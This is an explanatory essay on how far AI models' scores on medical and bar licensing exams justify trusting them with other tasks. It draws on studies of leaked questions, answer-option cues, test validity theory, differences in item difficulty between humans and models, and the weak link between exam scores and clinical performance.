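Answer options improve the odds of a guess, and their wording can also give clues to the answer. *PersianMedQA* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical exam questions by showing it only the four options, without the question. It chose correctly 35.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. On medical ethics it reached 46.8%, apparently because options that mention informed consent are usually right and options that propose withholding information from the patient are usually wrong, a pattern that a good test-taker would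 also use.

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that a model can also answer by choosing whichever option looks least wrong. The researchers took questions that models had got wrong and asked for every option that might be right. When a model named several, the correct one was among them in 79% to 94% of cases, so multiple choice can hide partial knowledge as well as exaggerate what a model knows. When the researchers replaced the tempting wrong option with meaningless characters, the models found the right answer 31% to 58% of the time. The low end is no better than guessing among the three remaining options.

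The simplest way to remove all this help is to hide the options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal did so in *From Small to Large*, the average accuracy of their 14 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models built specially for medicine lost the most. Guessing can't explain a fall that large. Even if a model could narrow every question it didn't know to two options and guessed between them, a score of 82% would mean it knew about 65% of the answers, well above 50.9%.

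But 50.9% probably understates the models' knowledge. Some exam questions, such as those asking which of several statements is true, have no single answer without their options, and a free-text answer can be reasonable without matching the key. Lasik and colleagues picked out questions that make sense without the options, and the best model they tested answered 63% of them correctly. Another AI model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well but not perfectly with those of medical experts. A senior physician who reviewed some of the disagreements found answers that addressed a valid reading of the question, but not the one the examiners intended.

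When people ask everyday questions, such as when a bakery closes, they don't give the assistant a list of answers to choose from. The lower of the two figures therefore better reflects the conditions in which people use assistants, even though it concerns medicine.

The instructions given with a question also affect scores. Lasik and colleagues found that an earlier set of instructions for the Polish exams had included a sample answer, which some models tended to copy. With simpler instructions and limits on the model's output, the average score of one medical model, Meditron3-70B, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%, though its medical knowledge was unchanged.

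### Whom GPT-4 beat

The dispute over OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on the bar exam is mainly about the other people in the comparison. GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400 (297 in some accounts), well above the usual pass mark of 270. Converting that score to a percentile requires other people's scores, and the bar examiners don't publish percentiles for this exam. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martinez looked for the source of OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's technical report gave no source, but a footnote in the original study mentioned a percentile chart "from a recent exam administration", and a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois does put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

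February is an unusual month for the bar exam. Most graduates sit it in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam, and repeaters score much lower on average. Martinez therefore recalculated GPT-4's position against other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
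| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, not the 45th, for the whole exam among those who passed. The original researchers reject Martinez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But GPT-4's percentile clearly depends on the comparison group, since the same answers put it near the top of one group and slightly below the middle of another. Someone who reads "top 10%" will probably assume the comparison is with lawyers, not with people retaking an exam they had failed.

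Martinez also checked the multiple-choice score and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original 75.7%. But the score varied with the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare request to answer the question, and 79.5% with worked examples and a carefully designed prompt. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

The essay score is less certain. Official graders train together, follow a detailed marking guide and don't know whose paper they are reading. The graders of GPT-4's essays were lawyers, but they had no official marking guide and compared its answers with sample answers from Maryland whose marks are unknown. At first they also knew which answers were GPT-4's. Even so, GPT-4 would have needed a much lower essay score to miss the usual pass mark.

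### Exams too new to have leaked

The best evidence against leaked questions is that models also do well on exams released near or after the end of their training data. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports that GPT-4 took all sections of the July 2022 bar exam, which was held ten months after the date past which it stopped solving Codeforces problems. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because Martinez describes the multiple-choice questions as official ones that the bar examiners had released, and those could predate the July 2022 exam.

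In February 2025, Losey gave six models an essay question from a 2024 bar exam. He judged that the model answer was too recent to be in their training data. He passed all six, with grades from B+ to D, though he thought experienced examiners might have failed the bottom two, one of which had invented a fact. A real candidate's answer, published by the examiners, was clearly better than any of the models' essays. This was one question graded by one person, but the models did well enough that memorization is an unlikely explanation.

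*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models from 2025 on a larger sample, 793 questions from Japan's national medical exams of 2019 and 2025. Their scores ranged from 95.6% for Grok-4 to 97.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores pool the two years, so better results on the 2019 exam could have raised them, but not by much. Even if all of Grok-4's roughly 35 mistakes were on the 2025 exam, it would still have got about 91% of that exam right, assuming each year supplied about half of the questions. It is less certain that the 2025 questions came too late to be in any of the four models' training data.

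Test makers can also avoid leaks by replacing the questions regularly. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents a medical benchmark whose questions can be regenerated, so there is no fixed set to leak.

Leaked questions inflate some scores and multiple-choice formats inflate most of them, but a strong model's pass on a medical or bar exam still reflects considerable knowledge of medicine or law. Even if the model scored 95% with every leaked question and every clue in the answer options removed, that would establish only the first of the four premises behind trusting it with a question about a bakery.

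## What a licensing exam shows about a person and about a model

When a state licenses a law graduate, it infers from 200 multiple-choice answers and some written work that this person is fit to advise clients for decades. For people, that inference is usually reasonable. The second premise behind trusting a model with the bakery question, that ability on an exam carries over to other tasks, requires a similar inference. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied when such inferences are justified.

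### Three kinds of validity

Testing specialists ask whether a test measures the right ability (construct validity) and whether its scores predict later performance (predictive validity). They also look at how fairly the questions represent the knowledge or tasks that the test covers (content validity).

A test can have one kind of validity without the others. A bar exam with only contract questions might measure knowledge of contract law very well, but it would have poor content validity as a test of general practice. A perfectly representative exam could still fail to predict who will serve clients well if the main difference between good and bad lawyers is whether they meet deadlines.

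Developers of AI benchmarks have been slow to check any of this. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, urge them to define what they want to measure, choose tasks that represent it and justify the claim that the test measures it. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the example of choosing a model to fill in tax forms because it scores well on reasoning. Anyone making that choice would first need evidence that models with higher reasoning scores are also better at filling in tax forms.

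Theorists disagree about what makes a test valid. The psychologist Denny Borsboom argues that a test is valid only if the ability it measures exists and causes the differences in scores. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl defined an ability by its expected relations to other abilities, so that a reasoning test, for example, should correlate with tests of working memory. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane asked whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score.

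Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach for research on what models can do, because Kane's offers little help in defining "reasoning". Kane's approach is better suited to a deployer, who mainly needs to know whether an exam score is good evidence that an assistant will give the right opening hours. Anyone can check those answers without a theory of reasoning.

Kane, who co-wrote the bar examiners' introduction to testing, holds that we validate a particular interpretation and use of a score, not the test itself. A bar exam score may be good evidence for licensing a law graduate but poor evidence for choosing a trial lawyer. We can therefore doubt what a model's score on the bar exam means without finding fault with the exam.

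### The bar exam in four steps

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Kane treats the path from a candidate's answers to a decision as a chain of inferences. Each inference needs its own evidence, and strong evidence for one can't make up for a lack of evidence for another. For the bar exam, the chain has four steps.

**Scoring** turns answers into marks. The evidence for this step is a correct answer key for the multiple-choice questions and, for the essays, trained graders who share a marking guide.

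**Generalisation** is the inference from a candidate's score on these questions to the score they would get on all the questions examiners might have asked. This is partly arithmetic. If a candidate could answer 75% of all possible questions, their score on a random 200 would be within about three percentage points of 75% roughly two-thirds of the time. Examiners reduce luck further by fixing the number of questions on each subject.

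**Extrapolation** means inferring how someone will do in legal work from how they answer exam questions. The exam tests whether a candidate can spot that a contract lacks an essential term when the question supplies all the facts. In practice, a client may forget to mention many of the facts, and the lawyer has to ask for them.

**Decision** goes from expected performance to an action, here granting a licence. It depends on where the state sets the pass mark and on how it weighs the harm done by a bad lawyer against the harm of turning away a good one.

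Extrapolating from exam scores to job performance is the weakest step even for people, because the exam tests so little of the job. Licensing authorities can accept this weakness because they don't rely on the exam alone.

### What else vouches for a candidate

In most American states, prospective lawyers must earn a law degree before taking the bar exam, and must also pass an ethics exam and a character check. Doctors must finish medical school and at least a year of supervised hospital training before getting a full licence. During that training, senior colleagues can see whether a trainee reads the chart, checks the date on a blood test and admits to not knowing something. New lawyers in most states do not have to practise under supervision, so the decision to license them depends more on the exam.

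Candidates also have everyday abilities that examiners take for granted, such as reading a shop sign, and test developers tend to drop questions about these for statistical reasons. They measure the correlation between success on each question and success on the rest of the test, and usually want it to be at least 0.20. A question that nearly everyone gets right can't separate strong candidates from weak ones, so it often fails this check. On one school chemistry test, a question that 94% of students answered correctly had a correlation of only 0.04.

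An exam for people can leave out easy questions without losing much information. But it then has few questions that directly test the abilities everyday lookups need, so a model's score on it gives little direct evidence of those abilities.

Researchers have tested whether doctors' licensing exam scores predict how they perform in practice. Norcini and colleagues (2014), in *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates*, studied patients hospitalized in Pennsylvania with heart attacks or heart failure. For each additional 20 points or so that a doctor had scored on the clinical knowledge part of the USMLE, a patient's relative risk of dying was about 4% lower. Cuddy and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Relationships Between USMLE Performance and Disciplinary Action in Practice*, found that a score one standard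 deviation higher on the same part was associated with about 25% lower odds of disciplinary action by a state medical board.

The evidence for lawyers is thinner. In *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (2019), the law professors Robert Anderson and Derek Muller linked lower bar exam scores in California to more professional discipline over a career. But discipline is a crude measure of a lawyer's work, because lawyers are more likely to be disciplined for misconduct than for mediocre advice.

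These findings support the use of licensing exams, and they probably understate how well scores predict people's work, because candidates who never passed don't appear among practising doctors and lawyers. Everyone in these studies had finished professional school, though, and the doctors had also trained in hospitals. So the studies show that a higher score predicts better work among people with this training, but they can't show what the same score predicts for a system with none.

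### The same four steps for a model

For a model, the first two steps are fairly well supported. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers as reliably for a model as for a person, though essay marks are less reliable, as the dispute over GPT-4 showed. Generalisation may even be stronger than for a human candidate, because a model can answer far more questions. On the 1,273 questions of MedQA, random variation in which questions were chosen would typically move a score of 96.86% by only about half a percentage point. Leaks aside, another set of the same size and kind should give nearly the same result.

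Most of the support for the extrapolation step is missing when the exam-taker is a model. The model was trained on more textbooks than any student has read, but no senior doctor has watched it on a ward for a year before the score comes out. Its developer may have run many other tests, and a deployer may have tried it for months. Those results would be evidence about the model, but they are separate from the exam, and a deployer who cites only the exam score has not used them.

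An exam can leave out a large part of a job. In *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) took 2,058 core tasks in business and finance, computing and management from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list the materials and tools that a practical exam on each task would need. Only 225 tasks, or 11%, needed no tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. Removing tasks that needed images or other special materials, and those unsuited to a remote practical exam, left 149, or about 7%.

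The 7% figure describes how much of the work in these fields a text-only exam could test, not how much of it models can do. It depends on one model's labels, and none of the three groups covers doctors or lawyers. Still, it shows how narrow a sample of office work a text-only exam is. For a human accountant, the gap between a written exam and a day with spreadsheets and email is small enough to ignore. But a model with no browser can't do the work that requires one, and a model with a browser may use it badly.

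Even within the 7%, the models' success on one task was a poor guide to their success on another. The researchers gave 13 models a practical exam for each task, using AI models to write and mark the exams. Two of the tasks belong to the same occupation, running an online shop. The models averaged 81.0% on working out order totals with taxes and shipping, but only 12.9% on calculating revenue, sales and expenses. An employer who saw a shopkeeper do the first task well would be unlikely to check the second.

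Some of that difference may come from faulty exams, since AI models wrote them and the automated checks could have missed errors. The models tested are also old by now, and models were improving quickly. Those released in 2024 averaged 40.5% across the exams, and those from 2025 averaged 66.5%. Whatever the exact scores, it is risky to assume that a model that does one task well will also do another well just because that is usually true of a shopkeeper.

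### Whether the same questions are hard

If models were simply very good candidates, their few mistakes would fall mostly on the questions people find hardest, and a high score would imply near-perfect results on easy ones.

In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, García-Hidalgo (2026) tested this on the January 2026 exams that Spain uses to select doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists for specialist training. García-Hidalgo ran GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models in 12 configurations, which varied the prompt and, for GPT-5.2, the amount of reasoning. The best configuration answered 94.8% of 839 questions correctly. For the 828 questions where the comparison was possible, the share of human candidates who answered correctly had a correlation of 0.40 with the share of configurations that did. A correlation of 1 would mean people and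 models ranked the questions in the same order of difficulty.

The correlation is modest partly because the models did so well. All 12 configurations got the same 81% of the questions right, so those questions can't be ranked by how hard the models found them. García-Hidalgo therefore simulated models with the same kind of ability as people, only more of it, and got a correlation of 0.63. The observed correlation was 0.40, so the high scores don't explain all of the mismatch, although the simulation assumes that the models' advantage is the same on every question. Images may be part of the explanation, because the models did worse on questions with a picture, even when they could see it.

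The Spanish study compares whole groups. Someone could object that a chatbot and a student of equal ability might still behave alike. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, tested that with a method that examiners use to find questions that are unfair to some group of candidates. A maths question with difficult wording, for instance, may trip up second-language speakers who know the maths. The method compares people from different groups who did equally well on the rest of the test. In its more reliable form, it fits this equation to each question:

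log-odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁R + b₂G + b₃(R × G)

R is the score on all the other questions, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, only ability matters. If b₂ isn't zero, the question favours one group. If b₃ isn't zero, the size or direction of that advantage changes with ability.

The team used 120 sets of answers from six chatbots, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The method flagged ten of the 40 questions in the maths section of a university entrance exam and ten of the 22 questions on the chemistry test described above, though at least one of the chemistry flags was unreliable. When the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of people, 50 times, it flagged none of the 40 maths questions.

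On the chemistry test, students and chatbots had similar averages, about 71% and 76%. The results on single questions were very different:

| What the question required | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting diagrams of particles in solution | 91.8% | 47.9% |
| Working from a gas volume to a mass in several stages | 82.7% | 45.8% |
| Seeing why the gas volumes in the question are comparable | 78.3% | 36.5% |
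| Tracking concentration as a solution changes | 42.9% | 91.7% |
| Applying conservation of mass to a whole experiment | 48.4% | 97.9% |
| Assigning oxidation states | 37.4% | 80.2% |

Across all 22 questions, the correlation between the students' and the chatbots' success rates was about −0.07, so knowing which questions the students found easy would not have helped predict which ones the chatbots would get right. The chatbots avoided some mistakes that students often make, such as thinking that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. They lost marks on diagrams and on wording that left something implicit.

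This is a small test, and the averages mix new chatbots with older ones such as GPT-4o, which did much worse. The newest models alone would show smaller gaps. Zeinfeld and colleagues also warn that the models may have seen some of the questions in training. The Spanish result is better evidence about strong models on professional exams. There, the order of difficulty for models partly matches the order for people, but less closely than it would if a model were simply a better candidate.

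Better models aren't necessarily more like people in this respect. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites earlier work in which smaller models sometimes matched human results more closely than larger ones. It also cites a study in which ten models consistently underestimated how hard 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam were for people. Models can still tell easier questions from harder ones to some extent, which fits the moderate correlation in Spain.

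Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) reject human tests for AI altogether in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. They argue that psychologists have calibrated such tests on particular groups of people, so the scores lose their usual meaning when something else takes the test. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, found that two personality questionnaires did not measure similar traits in people and in three models. But exam questions, unlike personality questionnaires, have right answers, and a model that names the correct diagnosis has got something right even if it got there in an unusual way. The argument against human tests therefore applies much more strongly to inferring a general ability from an exam than to counting the correct answers.

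### Why the inference is tempting

Nobody wonders whether a surgeon can read a bus timetable, and people tend to carry this habit over to models.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured this habit in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected nearly 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how people change their expectations about someone's answer to one question after seeing how that person did on another. They found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the tasks people would choose for them based on these expectations.

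People choose which tasks to give a model. They soon stop relying on a weak model because it makes obvious mistakes early on. But when a strong model answers a hard legal question well, people hand it related tasks without checking, including some that it can't do. A bar exam pass is especially persuasive, so it may lead people to trust a model with tasks nobody has tested it on.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou and colleagues tested several generations of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information, and had people judge how difficult the tasks were. The models tended to fail more often on tasks that people found harder, but the researchers found no level of difficulty low enough for people to trust the models completely. Even on easy tasks, the models made mistakes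 that human checkers sometimes missed.

Those models are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The Spanish exam results are more recent. All 12 configurations answered the same 81% of the questions correctly, which leaves less room for failures on easy questions than there was in 2024. But the correlation is modest, so the remaining failures aren't all on questions where a human examiner would expect them.

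### Whether abilities travel together in models too

The best objection to this argument is that abilities may be correlated in models too, for reasons specific to models. In people, scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, *g*. Models show a similar pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, also find that a few shared dimensions capture most of the variation across 44 benchmarks.

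One objection is that exam scores are still informative even though no model has been to medical school. Larger models with better training tend to improve at law, medicine, coding and reading comprehension together, so a model with a high exam score will probably also be better at reading a bakery's website. The objection is partly right, because everyday lookups require some skills that are probably related to general ability, such as noticing that a page is out of date or that two shops share a name.

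But these correlations describe how models rank against one another. Suppose five models score 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 97% on a licensing exam, and 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 57% on questions about opening hours. The correlation is perfect, because every gain on the exam comes with an equal gain on the opening hours questions. Yet the best model gets 43% of those questions wrong. A correlation can help a deployer choose between two models, but it doesn't show that either is good enough to use.

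We can trust a lawyer to read a shop sign mainly because nearly all adults can read one, including those who would fail the bar exam. People's abilities are also correlated, but that is a lesser reason. For a model, someone has to measure how well it does such simple tasks. The general factor reflects only the benchmarks used to calculate it, which may not include anything like an everyday lookup.

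## How well exam scores predict other performance

Exam scores can put models in the right order for a task without showing how often any of them gets it wrong. They can also be useless for ranking models that are all reliable. These invented results for four models show both cases:

| Model | Licensing exam | Opening hours | Bus times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 55% | 97% |
| B | 88% | 61% | 99% |
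| C | 93% | 68% | 96% |
| D | 96% | 74% | 98% |

The models come in the same order on opening hours as on the exam. Researchers measure this kind of agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. For n models without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On opening hours, every d is zero, so ρ is 1, yet even the best model gets 26% of the questions wrong. On bus times, the squared differences add up to 10, so ρ is exactly 0. The exam score doesn't help you choose a model for bus times, but the choice hardly matters because even the worst one is right 96% of the time.

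### Ten hospital cases for each exam question

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, tested directly whether success on MedQA predicts success with patients. They sorted the correct answers to MedQA questions into drugs and diagnoses. For each question, they then searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten progress notes in which the doctor's assessment and plan mentioned the same drug or diagnosis. For a question whose answer was Guillain-Barré syndrome, for example, the ten notes would be about patients whose doctors had written down that diagnosis. One would hope that a model that recognises the disease on the exam would also recognise it in most of these patients.

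Their main measure, α, is the chance that a model gets a hospital case right, given that it got the matching exam question right:

α = P(right on the hospital case | right on the exam question)

If exam answers were perfect predictors, α would be close to 1. The first three columns below are the paper's results for seven models, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | α | Cases after a wrong exam answer |
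|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLLama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | about 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | about 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | about 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | about 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | about 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | about 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.11 |

GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right but only 28% of the hospital cases, and its α was 0.29. Llama 3 scored much lower on the exam, at 54%, but got 48% of the cases right and had the highest α, 0.56.

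Alaa and colleagues conclude that a right exam answer is a weak predictor because α, a model's accuracy on the hospital cases whose exam question it got right, is little higher than its accuracy on all the cases. That comparison understates how well the exam predicts performance, because the overall figure includes the cases used to calculate α. It is fairer to compare α with the model's accuracy on the cases whose exam question it got wrong. If a model answers a share p of the exam questions correctly and gets a share A of all cases right, its accuracy on those remaining cases is (A − pα) / (1 − p), assuming the exam score covers the same questions as the cases.

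By that measure, JSL MedLlama got about 49% of cases right when it had answered the exam question correctly and about 18% when it hadn't. The gap is proportionally about as large or larger for three other models, but very small for GPT-4 and Chimera Llama. So for some models, a correct exam answer did indicate some knowledge of the particular drug or disease. But a deployer couldn't rely on that knowledge, because six of the seven models failed more than half of the cases even when they had answered the exam question correctly.

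The models' MedQA rankings did not predict their hospital rankings. The rank correlation between the two is about −0.04, although the paper describes the relationship as modest. The paper also describes GPT-4 as the MedQA leader, but its results show a higher score for PMY MedLLama. With only seven models, the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive. Leaving out GPT-4 and Llama 3 would raise the measured correlation to about 0.46.

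All seven models are old, and GPT-4's results are especially hard to interpret because it often gave no answer to the hospital notes. If those cases counted as errors, the 0.28 score understates its ability. Its 0.71 on MedQA is also well below the 86.1% reported elsewhere, so the test conditions probably lowered the result.

Some of the drop in scores from exam questions to hospital cases may come from matching them by answer. Two patients with the same diagnosis can have little else in common, and the researchers accept that a shared answer may not be the best measure of similarity. They also suggest that scores fell because the hospital cases had no answer options and the notes were full of details irrelevant to the decision. Both conditions are normal in hospitals, and also when an AI searches the web for a bakery.

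### What 168 studies found

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, reached a more favourable result by pooling 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 published studies. They compared how the models ranked on each clinical task with how they ranked on MedQA. The average rank correlation was 0.59, higher than for any of the 14 other benchmarks tested.

They also report Kendall's tau, which is easier to picture. It is the share of model pairs that the two tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For MedQA it was 0.52. Ignoring ties, the model with the higher exam score also did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

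This is good evidence that exam scores predict something. But much of the "clinical" performance in the pool was itself exam performance. Board exams and quizzes supplied 39% of the evaluations, and two thirds of all evaluations used multiple choice. The correlation with MedQA changes a great deal with the kind of task:

| Clinical task or source | Rank correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|
| Board exam questions | 0.76 |
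| Diagnosis | 0.70 |
| Written patient cases | 0.54 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 |
| Overall management of a patient | 0.48 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 |

Extracting information is the task on this list most like reading a closing time off a web page. Kendall's tau for that task was 0.20, which means the model with the higher exam score did better in only about 60% of pairs. That estimate comes from 13 tasks and could easily be far off.

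The individual correlations are very noisy, because each task had results for only 3.6 models on average. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were unpublished, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from the others. When they hid known scores to check the method, its estimates were off by about two points on average, so the estimation is probably a minor problem.

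The range of models tested helps explain the difference from the hospital experiment. Five of the seven models there scored between 0.49 and 0.61 on MedQA, whereas the pooled studies range from GPT-4 down to small open models that can do very little medicine. Models are much easier to rank correctly when some are far better than others.

More surprisingly, clinical performance also correlated with scores on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems (0.54), and HumanEval, a programming test (0.52). These two tests and MedQA probably all partly measure how capable a model is in general. If MedQA were predictive mainly because it measures medical knowledge, the arithmetic test should be a much weaker predictor than MedQA.

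### One general factor, or mostly one

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports that a general factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores, one of several similar findings. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) is the most useful source for this question because it includes tests designed to resemble paid work.

Zhu took scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Across 96 model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. A single weighted combination of the twelve scores accounted for 79.4% of the variation between models. The four benchmarks that cover professional work or tasks with many steps, such as operating software, correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

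This is the best evidence for the second premise. A model that ranks near the top on academic questions probably also ranks near the top on practical work, and there is no obvious reason everyday lookups should be a complete exception.

The cause of the general factor affects how much an exam score adds to what a deployer already knows. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factor is partly a proxy for model size. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them, tend to do better at nearly everything, so their scores rise together. People have no equivalent of a parameter count. Developers mostly don't publish sizes for the models in Zhu's data, but a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor.

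So a high exam score may largely reflect a model's size and recency, which its buyer already knew. But that isn't the whole explanation. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the leading factor still accounted for about 60% of the common variation, down from 74.5%.

A single capability score also misses some real differences. Zhu hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Using several factors instead of one reduced the squared error by only 0.037, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1, and this improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise finds that a single score predicts most benchmark results well, but cites an analysis that found a second pattern, nicknamed "Claudiness", in which models are strong at coding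 but weak at vision and mathematics. This pattern is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

Some exceptions are more dramatic but have less evidence behind them. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Yet the correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, is only 0.04. The paper includes correlations based on as few as five models, so this result is weak evidence that programming and knowledge are unrelated.

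### When every model scores near the top

Most of these correlations come from groups that mix strong and weak models. Someone deploying a model today usually chooses among strong ones, whose exam scores are nearly the same. The correlation within that group will be lower even if nothing else has changed.

The effect is easy to calculate if the relationship between exam and task is a straight line with even scatter around it. Call the correlation among all models r, and let u be the spread of exam scores in the smaller group divided by the spread in the full group. The correlation in the smaller group is then:

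r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose r is 0.59 and the best models' exam scores vary only a fifth as much as everyone's. Then r′ is about 0.14. The scatter around the line is as wide as before, but the models now sit so close together along it that the scatter decides most of the order. (Kim and Yoon's 0.59 is an average of rank correlations, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.)

Chance also plays a larger part when scores are near the maximum, because only a few questions separate first place from last. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked ten current models 319 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines. The worst model got 311 right and the best got 318. The researchers call rank correlations with these scores uninformative because the gap is so small.

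The same models' scores differed widely on the other two parts of the test. In 852 written cases, the question stated the clinical problem and gave the facts needed to solve it, and the models earned between 29% and 66% of the available points. In another 365 cases, the models received a complete laboratory report with little context and had to notice the problem themselves, and they earned between 18% and 45%.

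Zhao and colleagues rightly don't attribute the whole drop to harder tasks. The guideline questions were multiple-choice, whereas doctors' marking schemes for the open cases gave credit for many separate points, including naming a source for the rule the model had applied. Longer answers tended to score higher. A score of 45% therefore doesn't mean that 55% of the advice was wrong, and the models avoided most of the dangerous errors the doctors listed. A hospital that saw only the guideline scores would think the ten models were interchangeable, but on the laboratory reports the best model earned more than twice as many points as the worst.

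The models' ranking also differed between the two sets of open cases. OpenEvidence, a medical search product, came seventh on the first set and first on the second. The rank correlation between the sets was 0.19, but with ten models it could plausibly be anything from −0.51 to 0.73.

A similar gap appears across medical benchmarks. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 of them and found that leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style tests but 45% to 69% on tests of practice. The ranges come from different models on different tests. They also probably exaggerate the gap, because researchers tend to build new benchmarks when models have mastered the old ones, and they choose tasks that models still fail.

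Error rates can be worth measuring even when average scores are high. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on 100 cases based on real questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. Specialists rated more than 4,000 possible actions for how much good or harm each would do. Following a model's advice carried a risk of severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the safest model and 24.6% for the least safe. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a test the patient needed. The automatic grader was strict about omissions, so these rates describe what could happen if a doctor treated the advice as complete. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any model's advice.

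### When patients ask the questions

The writer of an exam question knows which facts matter and includes them all. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which members of the public had to decide for themselves which facts mattered and include them.

Doctors wrote the ten scenarios, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026). In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* reports that there were 1,298 participants, all in the UK. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, and the rest used whatever source they liked.

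The people who used chatbots made no better decisions than the people who didn't, even though the same models had done well on standard tests that don't involve users. In the conversations, the researchers saw that people often didn't know what to tell the model, that small changes in wording produced very different answers, and that users couldn't separate the good advice from the bad advice that came with it.

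In the trial, people who used the models did no better than the comparison group, which doesn't mean they did worse, and the comparison group could search the web. The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. But the trial tested the whole process from a person's first question to their decision, and an exam score covers only one part of that process.

Users leaving out important details is probably less of a problem for everyday lookups than for medical questions. A patient may not know that a stiff neck is worth mentioning. Someone who asks about the bakery on Mill Street may forget to name the town, but the assistant can ask for it or use the phone's location.

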